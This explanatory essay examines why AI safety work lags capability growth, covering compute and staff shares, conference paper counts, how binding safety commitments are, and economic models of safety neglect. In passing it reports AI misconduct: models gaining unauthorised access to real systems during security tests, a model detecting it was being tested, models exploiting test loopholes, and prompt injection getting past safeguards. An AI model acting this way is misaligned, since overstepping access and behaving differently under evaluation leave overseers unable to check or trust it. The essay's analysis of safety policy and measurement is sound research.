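# Why safety work lags capability growth when formal safety commitments repeatedly fail

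## Safety work, lag and commitment defined

A formal safety commitment is a written, public undertaking by an organisation to keep its products or operations from causing harm. It may be a single sentence of principle or a legal duty. Organisations in fast-moving technical fields often make such commitments, fall short of many of them and then make new ones. Meanwhile, they continue to put much less effort into safety than into making their systems more powerful. Artificial intelligence is the current example. Others include chemical firms, aircraft makers, software companies and the ministries that ran Soviet industry.

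The sequence can unfold within months, as it did at Anthropic, a frontier developer, meaning one of the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its founders say they left a rival, OpenAI, to build a company that put safety first, as Vox reported in *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023). In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling severe risks, and dropped a commitment to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. In July it reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to a failure of operational security and described changes the company had made. In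 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down until safety research could catch up, as the law firm Holland & Knight recounts in *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026).

Asking for safety to catch up assumes that it is behind. Many people share this assumption. For example, a chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, opens with the judgement that work on responsible AI is not keeping pace with deployment. But "behind" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

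### Safety work and capability work

Capability work makes a system more powerful, faster, cheaper or more widely used. Safety work is the research, testing, engineering and oversight meant to prevent a system from causing harm. It includes reliability work where failure causes harm, such as fixing an autopilot that disengages without warning, but not fixing a chatbot that misformats its bullet points. Stanford HAI lists reliability and safety as separate dimensions, which is reasonable for software in general but would be awkward in a chemical plant, where a sticking valve is both a reliability problem and a safety problem.

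Safety work is defined by its purpose, which can differ from its effect. For example, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models to follow instructions. Paid workers judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer then trains the first model to score well by those predictions. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique, later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. In Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the interviewer Rob Wiblin credits the technique with making ChatGPT possible. The same hour of work can make a model both better behaved and easier to sell, so it can't be divided into safety hours and commercial hours.

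Test scores have the same problem. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models on common safety benchmarks and found that scores on many of them correlated closely with general capability and the amount of computation used in training. A company could therefore report steady progress on "safety" simply by building larger models. That progress can be real, since a more capable model may make fewer errors, but such scores are poor evidence of safety work beyond ordinary development.

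Anyone measuring safety and capability work separately needs a rule for work that advances both. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count anything with a positive effect on capability as capability work, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, lean the same way, because a company under a limit on capability work would have a strong incentive to relabel it. They note that the most robust rule would count everything an AI company does as capability work, but they reject it partly because it would leave the company unable to use its remaining computing power for safety.

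Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) classified about 6% of research computing in one sample week as safety work. The company counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. A rule like this suits the policing of a slowdown, but it will tend to understate safety work when used to measure it.

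A frontier developer must divide limited computing power (compute) and a limited number of skilled researchers among competing uses. Economist Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) sorts the uses of compute into three: serving customers, research that makes models stronger, and research that makes them safer. A chip used for one is unavailable for the other two. Anthropic runs its compute as a single shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split. In the first half of 2026, serving customers accounted for at most 27% of its $8.95 billion compute bill, and training, research and internal use for at least 66%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which drew on the company's accounts. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported from the company's draft prospectus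 that safety research also competes with model development for staff and money.

### Three meanings of lag

Safety work may lag by taking a small share of total effort, by growing more slowly than capability work, or by falling behind the risk, so that the gap between the safety work a system needs and the safety work it gets widens over time. Suppose capability effort triples in each period while safety effort quadruples from a much lower start. Safety work would then have a small share at first but grow faster than capability work, and it could still fall further behind the risk if the need for it grew quickly enough.

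| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability effort | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| Safety effort | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Safety's share of the total | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| Gap between the two | 98 | 292 | 868 |
| Safety effort needed, if need grows in step with capability | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Safety effort needed, if need grows with the square of capability | 2 | 18 | 162 |

Safety lags throughout when measured by share, which reaches only 3.4%. It does not lag in growth, since it grows faster than capability work and its share rises every period, yet the absolute gap between the two widens from 98 to 868. A company spokesman and a critic could therefore draw opposite conclusions from correct figures in the same accounts.

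The gap is the more misleading of these figures. If the two growth rates held, the gap would keep widening until period 14, and safety effort would overtake capability effort in period 15. A gap should be expected to widen when a small quantity grows somewhat faster than a large one, so for a long time the widening is little evidence of whether safety effort is catching up.

Whether safety work is keeping up with risk depends partly on how much work the risk requires, which share and growth don't measure. The last two rows of the table show how much this matters. In both, safety effort exactly meets the need at the start. If the need grows in proportion to capability, the company in the example ends with nearly twice the safety work it requires. If the need grows with the square of capability, perhaps because each new ability can combine with all the others, the company ends with less than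 a fifth of what it requires, a shortfall of 130.

Nobody knows the real curve for AI, but Gan's model gives some idea of what it would have to include. In the model, some of the danger comes from the months a developer spends with an AI system of a given strength, because the system may misbehave at any time. The rest comes from each increase in strength, no matter how quickly the developer makes it. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that scales down all later danger, so early work protects more than late work.

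Gan also assumes that safety learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount, which matters for the first meaning of lag. If total compute doubles every six months, the amount in a constant 5% share doubles too. Under Gan's assumption, that growth doesn't speed up safety learning, so a small share is worrying however large the amount. If learning depends on the amount instead, a developer can hold the share steady and still learn faster every month.

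Records of actual harm come closest to direct evidence on the third meaning. The AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of about 55%. But Stanford HAI notes that human editors assemble the collection from submissions, and that it is skewed towards English-language media and cases that attract attention. More people also used AI in 2025, so incidents would have risen somewhat even if each use was as safe as before. And a count of past incidents cannot measure the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened, which is what frontier developers' own policies mostly concern.

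### Why a small share does not prove under-supply

Safety work is under-supplied when a decision-maker does less of it than it would choose if it bore all the harm its systems might cause. This is the case if one more unit of safety work would prevent harm worth more than the unit costs. Safety's share of a company's resources is not enough to establish this. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found that the final training runs of OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, took only a small part of each company's research compute. That small share doesn't mean the companies neglect training their models, because experiments need more machines.

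Compute shares are a doubtful measure of safety effort for a related reason. Some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power, a point that Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* attributes to Anthropic. A company might put a tenth of its best people but only a fiftieth of its chips into safety, and its compute share would then understate its effort. The error can also run the other way, since a large budget might go to work that doesn't reduce risk.

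Better evidence would show what additional safety work could achieve, and Gan's calculation takes this form. It starts from a developer that gives 5% of its compute to safety and, in one scenario, faces a 75% chance of catastrophe over the whole period of rapid development. Moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts that chance to 51%, and customers lose about two months' worth of service. With a starting chance of 25%, the same policy cuts it to 14%. If the true numbers were close to these, 5% would be far too little by almost any standard that counted the harm. But Gan says explicitly that they rest on judgements about risk and are not estimates of it, so a reader who doubts the judgements can doubt the conclusion.

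It would also help to know who would bear the harm. Economists call harm that a decision causes to other people an externality, and a company that ignores it will tend to invest too little in safety even if its calculations are otherwise perfect. Signs that an organisation knew of useful safety work and left it undone would also count as evidence. Surveys provide only indirect evidence of this. Stanford HAI reports that 48% of organisations named budget constraints as an obstacle to responsible AI work, but most departments in most companies would also say that their budgets limit their work.

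### How strongly a commitment binds

Commitments differ in the consequences of breaking them. The weakest is a statement of principle, which names a value or a danger but no particular act. For example, the governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 acknowledged that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI (Bengio, Clare et al., *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). They could hardly breach that statement, because it didn't require them to do anything specific.

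A voluntary pledge names an act, and the penalty for breaking it is embarrassment. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to the control of AI systems much smarter than people. Because "to date" fixed the amount, the pledge shrinks as a share of OpenAI's compute as the company grows. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. A fifth of the earlier amount is roughly 2% of the later one, though the compute OpenAI had "secured" may have included chips on order, which would raise the figure.

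The next kind of commitment is a company policy that the company can revise. In AI this is usually a safety framework, a developer's published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding which safeguards its models need. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Many frameworks contain if-then commitments, which require the company to apply stronger safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. Such a policy is far more detailed than a pledge and can govern what staff do from day to day. Some frameworks also include an escape clause, which lets the company relax the rules under stated conditions. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI added one in 2025 allowing it to loosen its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.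 Bengio and colleagues also found that when a developer decides the remaining risk is acceptable, no established mechanism exists for anyone to check that decision before release.

A contract gives another party the right to sue if it is broken. Frontier developers have trouble using contracts for safety commitments to one another because US antitrust law, chiefly the Sherman Act, restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. Holland & Knight warns that a joint promise to slow down until safety research catches up could look like such an agreement, and that existing legal exemptions offer only partial protection.

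Laws with penalties are the most binding form of commitment, provided that someone can detect a breach and the penalty exceeds the gain. Several US states now require AI companies to describe their safety practices in public. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) supports these laws and argues that transparency alone is no longer enough. Dean and Larsen want companies to move to more binding commitments in stages. Developers would first publish how they divide their compute in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and then, as soon as possible, in financial disclosures or under regulation, where a false statement would carry liability.

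This ranking orders commitments by how binding they are, not by how much they require. A law may require a company to publish a safety policy but let the company decide almost everything in it, while a company may promise much more in a voluntary pledge.

### Five outcomes

Suppose a developer promises that outside experts will test every new model before release. It has kept the promise if the experts test each model with enough time and access to find serious faults, and if the developer is prepared to act on what they find.

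A company keeps a promise to run safety tests only in letter if it runs them but the results could not have changed anything. Rodriguez describes a case close to this. Researchers testing OpenAI's model Astra found that about half the time it could detect that it was being tested, and they told the company that they could not say whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. Whether OpenAI kept its promise only in letter depends on what it had promised to do with the testers' conclusions.

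An organisation misses a promise when it ships a model untested, or lets a deadline pass with the work undone, while the promise still stands. It rewrites a promise when it changes the terms first. On 5 May 2026, Anthropic moved the target date for one item on its safety roadmap from 15 May to 30 September. If it had waited until after 15 May, it would have missed the target. Anthropic said it had moved the resources to a different safety goal that it thought more valuable, so this revision may not have reduced safety work. The February change to its scaling policy was more serious because it removed a condition that had applied regardless of what competitors did.

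These outcomes apply to individual promises, so one company can have several of them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), by the commentator thezvi, describes an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin listed Anthropic's disappointing acts, including its weaker scaling policy. Amodei replied with a list of costly ones, including delaying a powerful model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Both lists can be accurate, though several of the items on them were never commitments.

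Some promises are impossible to verify. Anthropic's prospectus does not disclose how much the company has spent on safety research, The Indian Express reported, so an outsider could not use it to check a promise about that spending. Compute is easier to trace than most things because chips can be counted, but Gan observes that telling safety research from capability research is harder than seeing that chips are in use. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every task their chips perform, publish descriptions of a random sample of the projects they classify as non-capability work, and submit the whole account to an outside auditor. Without some such arrangement, a developer could keep a promise about safety's share of its compute and be unable to prove it.

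## How far safety work trails capability work in AI

### Computing power and staff

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier developer that has published a figure for safety's share of its computing power. It reported that safety work took up 6% of the compute it used for AI research from 13 to 20 July 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment (getting a model to act as people intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and evaluation tests among the work the company counted as safety. AI companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, according to Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). If OpenAI published such a figure, outsiders could much more easily check its pledge of 20% of its 2023 compute for safety.

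One week is a small sample. A large training run in that week would have lowered safety's share, and a lull between runs would have raised it.

The percentage also doesn't show how large the amount has become. If 6% of Anthropic's compute bill for training, research and internal use went to safety, that was about $350 million in the first half of 2026. In all of 2023, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure for all purposes, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. This estimate of safety spending is rough, because one week's share may not hold for half a year and some internal use isn't research. Still, Anthropic's safety researchers probably use more computing power today than the entire company did three years ago. That is less reassuring if Gan is right that safety learning depends on the share.

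Staff numbers are harder to find. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked leading AI companies for theirs, and they declined. Olson then turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the firm identified 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The four companies together had more than 11,000 employees, so those safety staff made up at most 3.4%.

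Glass.ai tried to count generously, considering people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and even participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay outsiders to find faults. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still called the estimate too low, and again declined to give their own figures. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that the estimate of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the true number.

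Dividing safety staff by all staff is also misleading, because most employees of an AI company don't do research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. Vacancies are a poor guide to existing staff, but if a tenth of the 11,000 employees were researchers, the 373 safety staff would equal about a third of the research workforce. That figure would overstate safety's share, since many of the 373 are probably not researchers, so the fair figure must lie between it and the share of all staff.

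A narrower definition of safety staff gives far smaller numbers. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists about 30 full-time technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. These are estimates based on research agendas and published output, and they exclude people who work on safety only part of the time. Glass.ai later found 254 people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI together. Even allowing for xAI and the later date, the total depends heavily on who counts as safety staff.

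### Published research

Academic papers provide a longer record. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026. One project used a language model to sort them all by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety (frontier risks and misaligned models); truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The safety class contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, and their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%.

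The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place, but the three conferences had similar shares in earlier years. A more serious problem is that the model classified each paper from its title and abstract. Researchers may have started to describe familiar work as safety research once the subject became popular, and the classifier could have counted this as a change in the work itself. The categories also overlap. Some of the reliability papers are probably safety work too, and 457 of the safety papers concern alignment training, much of which also serves capability.

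A count of conference papers misses a lot of safety research, which often appears in preprints, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts. For example, the classifier found only nine papers on control, the study of how to prevent damage from an AI system that may be working against its operators. The remaining 91.7% of papers in 2026 include work on fairness and reliability, as well as general machine learning research that frontier developers may never use, so they don't all represent work on making frontier models stronger.

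The rise is also weak evidence about the frontier developers themselves. Researchers at Google DeepMind contributed to 107 safety papers over the whole period, those at OpenAI to 74 and those at Anthropic to 51. Most of the growth has come from people outside the organisations that specialise in safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of the safety organisations, programmes or funders that the project tracked. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available full texts did.

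Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, and used a language model to judge from each title whether the item concerned safety. The estimated safety share had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind and fallen at Anthropic. The samples are small and the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, so the ranking is weak evidence. Finke also suggests that Anthropic's share may have fallen only because its product teams had more to announce.

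Readers of the study argued that its figures could understate or overstate companies' focus on safety. One pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts on a separate alignment site, which Finke had not searched, so its safety share was too low. Another noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science research, which lowers its safety share for reasons unrelated to its language models. The most damaging objection is that frontier developers seldom publish research that makes their best models stronger, though many publish safety work, so a company could double its secret capability research without changing its published safety share. Finke concedes that the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades companies' safety practices, is a much better guide.

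### Growth

At the three conferences, safety papers multiplied by 111 between 2019 and 2026, while papers in the other classes grew less than fourfold, from roughly 3,000 to 11,000. The absolute gap still widened, from about 3,000 papers to about 10,000.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found slower growth in a much larger body of work. Its counts of English-language AI safety articles imply a world total of about 56,000 from 2019 to 2024. Over that period, the annual number with an American author rose by 66% and the number with a Chinese author by 365%. ETO doesn't compare these counts with the growth of AI research as a whole, so they don't show how safety's share changed. They also include little work from frontier developers. The ten companies with the most articles include IBM, Bosch and Baidu, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

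The AI safety workforce grew from about 400 full-time staff worldwide in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, including people who work on policy, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. The wiki is summarising the same analysis that listed 15 researchers at OpenAI. The number of technical staff grew more slowly, by 21% a year.

The resources behind capability work have grown faster than any of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures each developer's computing capacity by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. By this measure, OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic's grew nearly sixfold in 2025 alone, though the starting and ending figures are both uncertain by tens of per cent.

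| Measure | Period | Change | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers at three conferences | 2019–2026 | 9 to 999 | ×2.0 |
| Other papers at those conferences | 2019–2026 | about 3,000 to 11,000 | ×1.2 |
| Safety articles with a US author | 2019–2024 | up 66% | ×1.1 |
| Safety articles with a Chinese author | 2019–2024 | up 365% | ×1.4 |
| Full-time safety staff worldwide | 2022–2025 | about 400 to 1,100 | ×1.4 |
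| OpenAI's compute, in H100 equivalents | end of 2023 to end of 2025 | 103,000 to 1,743,000 | ×4.1 |
| Anthropic's compute, in H100 equivalents | end of 2024 to end of 2025 | 209,000 to 1,190,000 | ×5.7 |

The rows of the table measure different things, so the table doesn't prove that capability work is growing three or four times as fast as safety work. Not all compute goes to capability work. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users. Research had a larger share in 2024, so OpenAI's research compute grew more slowly than its total compute.

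Adding compute also speeds up progress less than proportionately. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. Under that formula, a company that quadruples its research compute but not its labour progresses only about 1.9 times as fast.

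METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI doing the research. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute to test their ideas.

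Safety research at Anthropic would have had to speed up about twofold to match capability work. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it did. AI presumably helps safety researchers too, so a safety staff that grows by 40% a year could increase its output by much more than 40%. Comparable figures are missing for safety and capability work at the same company, in the same unit, at two different dates.

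### The case against a lag

Safety's share of conference papers has risen about 25-fold in seven years, and someone could cite this growth to deny that safety work is lagging. On this view, the field looks small because it started late, with only nine papers, and critics are wrong to call it neglected.

One innocent explanation for the late start is that some safety research needs capable models. Researchers could hardly study how a language model schemes against its users, or how to monitor thousands of AI agents, before such systems existed. The topics of the conference papers fit this explanation. From 2020 to 2022, the largest safety topic was adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to fool a model. Interpretability overtook it in 2023, and work on deception, monitoring and tests for dangerous capabilities grew from almost nothing.

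Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that safety work at Anthropic received 12% of the compute used in research that AI carried out, twice its share of research compute overall. AI may be shifting research towards safety, in which case safety's overall share could rise as AI takes over more of the research. But the percentage may be higher only because AI-run projects include fewer of the huge training runs that dominate the total, which would make it weak evidence of a change in priorities.

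Finally, product teams may do much of the safety engineering, and an outside count would miss that work. An engineer who builds a filter against dangerous requests may have a job title that doesn't mention safety. This makes Anthropic's objection to the Glass.ai estimate plausible, but it would be more convincing if the company had supplied a number. The same secrecy also hides engineers who make models faster and cheaper.

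The rising number of papers shows that safety research isn't stagnating, but it is weaker evidence that safety work arrives in time. If researchers can study a dangerous ability only after a model has it, every new ability comes with a period when nobody understands its risks well. Developers can shorten that period by delaying a model's release while they study it, but the growth in papers doesn't show that they do.

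### Whether safety methods keep pace with risk

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which covers evidence from before December 2025, describes both progress and decline. Bengio and colleagues judge that general-purpose AI systems are, on the whole, becoming more reliable and secure. Greater capability also led several developers to add safeguards to models they released in 2025, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

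Defences against misuse have also improved, but from a low level. An earlier update in the same series, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), records a falling success rate for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time.

If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 50% chance over ten attempts would mean about 7% for each one. A developer could then truthfully report that its safeguards stop 93% of attacks by skilled people, but an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. Halving the success rate of a single attempt would only reduce this to about 82%. Real attempts aren't independent, and attackers who learn from failure should do better than these figures. Safeguards can therefore stop a steadily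 growing share of attempts and still fail against anyone persistent.

Testing is the clearest example of safety methods falling behind. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. A test that worked on a weaker model may therefore work less well on a stronger one, even if the developer puts in as much effort. In a later example, OpenAI's Astra could often detect that researchers were testing it.

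Tests can also miss faults when a model does not detect that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, so a developer relying on those benchmarks would have seen no reason to withhold the models.

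None of this fully measures how far safety methods fall short of the risks. Engineers in older safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability targets, whereas AI developers cannot yet give robust numerical assurances that a model will avoid a particular harm. Without such a target, the shortfall is hard to measure. In a statement carried by AAP, Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, called the gap between technological progress and effective safeguards "a critical challenge". He said that the gap remained, which is a weaker claim than saying it was growing.

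Still, the evidence on testing suggests a widening gap, and it predates METR's finding that development at Anthropic had doubled in speed. Safety testing is probably falling behind the risk, though the direction is less clear for safeguards against misuse. There is much stronger evidence that safety work receives a small share of effort. Its shares of compute, staff and papers are all below 10%, and correcting the known faults in these figures would probably not bring safety work level with capability work. The claim that safety work is growing more slowly than capability work has the least support. It is false for conference papers and untested inside the companies, where the difference matters most. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, so its next compute figure could be the first direct evidence of whether safety's share at a frontier developer is rising or falling.

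## Why an organisation neglects safety even without rivals

An organisation can neglect safety even without competition, which people often blame when companies do too little safety work. NASA had no American rival for its crewed flights, yet it lost two space shuttles and their crews, in 1986 and 2003, to faults it had known about for years. Such neglect has at least four possible causes. The organisation's owners may not have to pay for all the harm it causes. Managers may reward only the work they can measure. Preventing an accident may earn nobody any credit, and a fault that has not yet caused an accident may come to look normal.

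### Harm that exceeds a company's assets

A company that never pays for the harm it causes has no financial reason to prevent it. Courts can give it one by awarding damages, but Shavell (1986) shows in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a company will treat any liability above its assets as if it were equal to its assets, since it can't lose more than it has.

Suppose a company runs a system with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected loss to society is $100 million. If the company has $1 billion in assets, its own expected loss is only $10 million, and the other $90 million falls on the victims or on whoever compensates them. The company may therefore run a system that it should shut down. If the system brings in a profit of $50 million, the owners expect to gain $40 million, while society expects to lose $50 million. The company may also spend too little on safety. Spending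 $10 million to halve the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the company only $5 million.

In Shavell's notation, x is the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident given that care, ℓ the harm and y the company's assets. Society does best when x + p(x)ℓ is smallest, but a risk-neutral company minimises x + p(x)y. For example, suppose that every $10 million of safety spending halves the remaining chance of the $10 billion disaster.

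| Company's assets | Safety spending it chooses | Remaining chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | nothing | 1% |
| $2 billion | $5 million | 0.7% |
| $5 billion | $18 million | 0.3% |
| $10 billion | $28 million | 0.14% |

The $10 billion company spends as much on safety as society would want because it can pay for the whole harm, while the $1 billion company, which can't, spends nothing even though it knows the odds exactly.

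These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires, which gives it a stronger incentive to take care. If courts required $28 million of care, the $5 billion company would comply, since its best alternative is to spend $18 million on care and expect to pay about $14 million in damages. The two smaller companies would still save money by ignoring the rule. Shavell's comparison of the two rules assumes that care takes effort rather than money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, argues that the comparison changes if care costs money.

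Insurance can help, but the company has little reason to buy it. A fair premium for full cover would be $100 million if the company took no care, and nine-tenths of that would pay for harm the company could otherwise leave to others. If a law made the insurance compulsory, the company would face the full expected cost of running the system. It would also take proper care if the insurer could check its precautions and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer couldn't, the company would have even less reason to take care, because the policy would protect its own $1 billion.

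A government could instead require companies to hold a minimum level of assets, which *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also examines. This would shut out some companies that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. Direct safety regulation avoids that problem, but a regulator has to know what good practice is, and a company that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the risk that remains.

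The main objection to this mechanism is that it covers few cases. Most accidents cost far less than the assets of the companies that cause them, so limited liability can't explain why a rich company neglects ordinary injuries. The mechanism also assumes that the company knows p(x). AI developers don't, and a company that has to guess at the risk could spend too much on safety as easily as too little. Shavell also treats the company as a single decision-maker with its own money at stake, but NASA's managers had none of their own assets at stake in a launch. The United States paid for the recovery from the 1986 accident, which cost $12 billion by a White House committee's estimate.

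### Rewards for what managers can measure

Safety can suffer even when the employer would bear all the harm. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a factory worker who is paid by output and so wears out the machines.

In the simplest version, an employee divides effort between output, t₁, and safety work, t₂. The effort costs the employee C(t₁, t₂) and brings the employer a benefit B(t₁, t₂). The employer can't observe safety work and has only a noisy measure of output, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is a random error with variance σ². It pays a wage of αx + β, where β is fixed and α is the bonus per unit of measured output. This arrangement is worth αt₁ + β − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ² to the employee, where r measures the employee's dislike of risk.

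The employee adds output effort until one more unit costs as much as the bonus pays, so that C₁ = α (the subscript means the cost of a little more effort on task 1). Safety work earns no bonus, so the employee does it only until more of it would become a burden, which is where C₂ = 0. That can be a fair amount, because people do some work out of interest or conscience. But if the two tasks compete for time and attention, every extra unit of output effort displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of safety work. Here C₁₂ measures how much harder effort on one task makes the other, and C₂₂ how quickly safety work itself becomes tiring. The best bonus for the employer to offer is then:

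α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The numerator is the value of a little more output minus the value of the safety work it displaces. The denominator rises with the noise in the measure and with the employee's dislike of risk, because both make bonuses an expensive way to motivate people.

Suppose the employer can measure output perfectly, and an extra hour spent on output is worth $100 but displaces 0.8 hours of safety work. If an hour of safety work is worth $50, the best bonus is $60 per extra hour of output. If it is worth $150, the best bonus is minus $20, meaning the employer should penalise extra output. An employer who overlooks the displaced safety work will offer $100 in both cases.

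The effect is strongest when the employee cares only about total hours. Someone content to work 40 hours for a fixed salary will divide them however the employer asks, but if offered even a small bonus for output, they will spend all 40 on output and none on safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job has no value without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus.

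The main objection also comes from that result, since the employer in the model understands the problem and sets pay to avoid it. The model is partly meant to explain why so many real jobs have fixed pay, and it predicts neglect only if the employer undervalues safety or someone else rewards the employer for output. In the model, the employer can also avoid the problem by giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one employee and the rest to another. A company could, for example, set up a separate safety team on fixed salaries. But this works only for tasks that can be separated, and a machine operator's checks can't be handed to a colleague in another department.

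Managers of listed companies do face outside pressure, because investors judge them against analysts' profit forecasts. eBay once missed a quarterly forecast by one cent, and its share price fell by 22%. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether this pressure affects injuries. They combined company accounts with the US safety regulator's injury records for individual workplaces from 2002 to 2011. Their sample had 35,350 observations, each for one workplace in one year, from 868 firms, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). They compared firms that met or barely beat the forecast with firms that missed it or beat it comfortably.

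OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports that about one worker in 24 was injured in a year at firms that only just met financial benchmarks, against one in 27 at other firms, a difference of about 12%. The injuries were associated with heavier workloads and with unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight.

The study is observational, so something else could have caused firms both to narrowly meet their forecasts and to have more injuries. But the obvious alternatives fit the data poorly. If failing firms were more dangerous, injuries should have been most common at firms that missed their forecasts. A surge in orders should have caused the most injuries at firms that comfortably beat their forecasts. The study is weaker evidence about catastrophes, which are too rare to appear in such data. It does suggest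 that managers will sacrifice some safety to meet a number that outsiders are watching, even when no rival forces them to.

### Credit for accidents that never happen

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) quotes an engineer at a car company who made the complaint in its title. Prevention is hard to credit when accidents are rare. Suppose one manager runs a plant with a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, and another has worked hard to cut that chance to 1%. The first has an 82% chance of going ten years without a serious accident, and the second has a 90% chance. Head office will usually see no accidents at either plant, and the first manager will have had more time for production.

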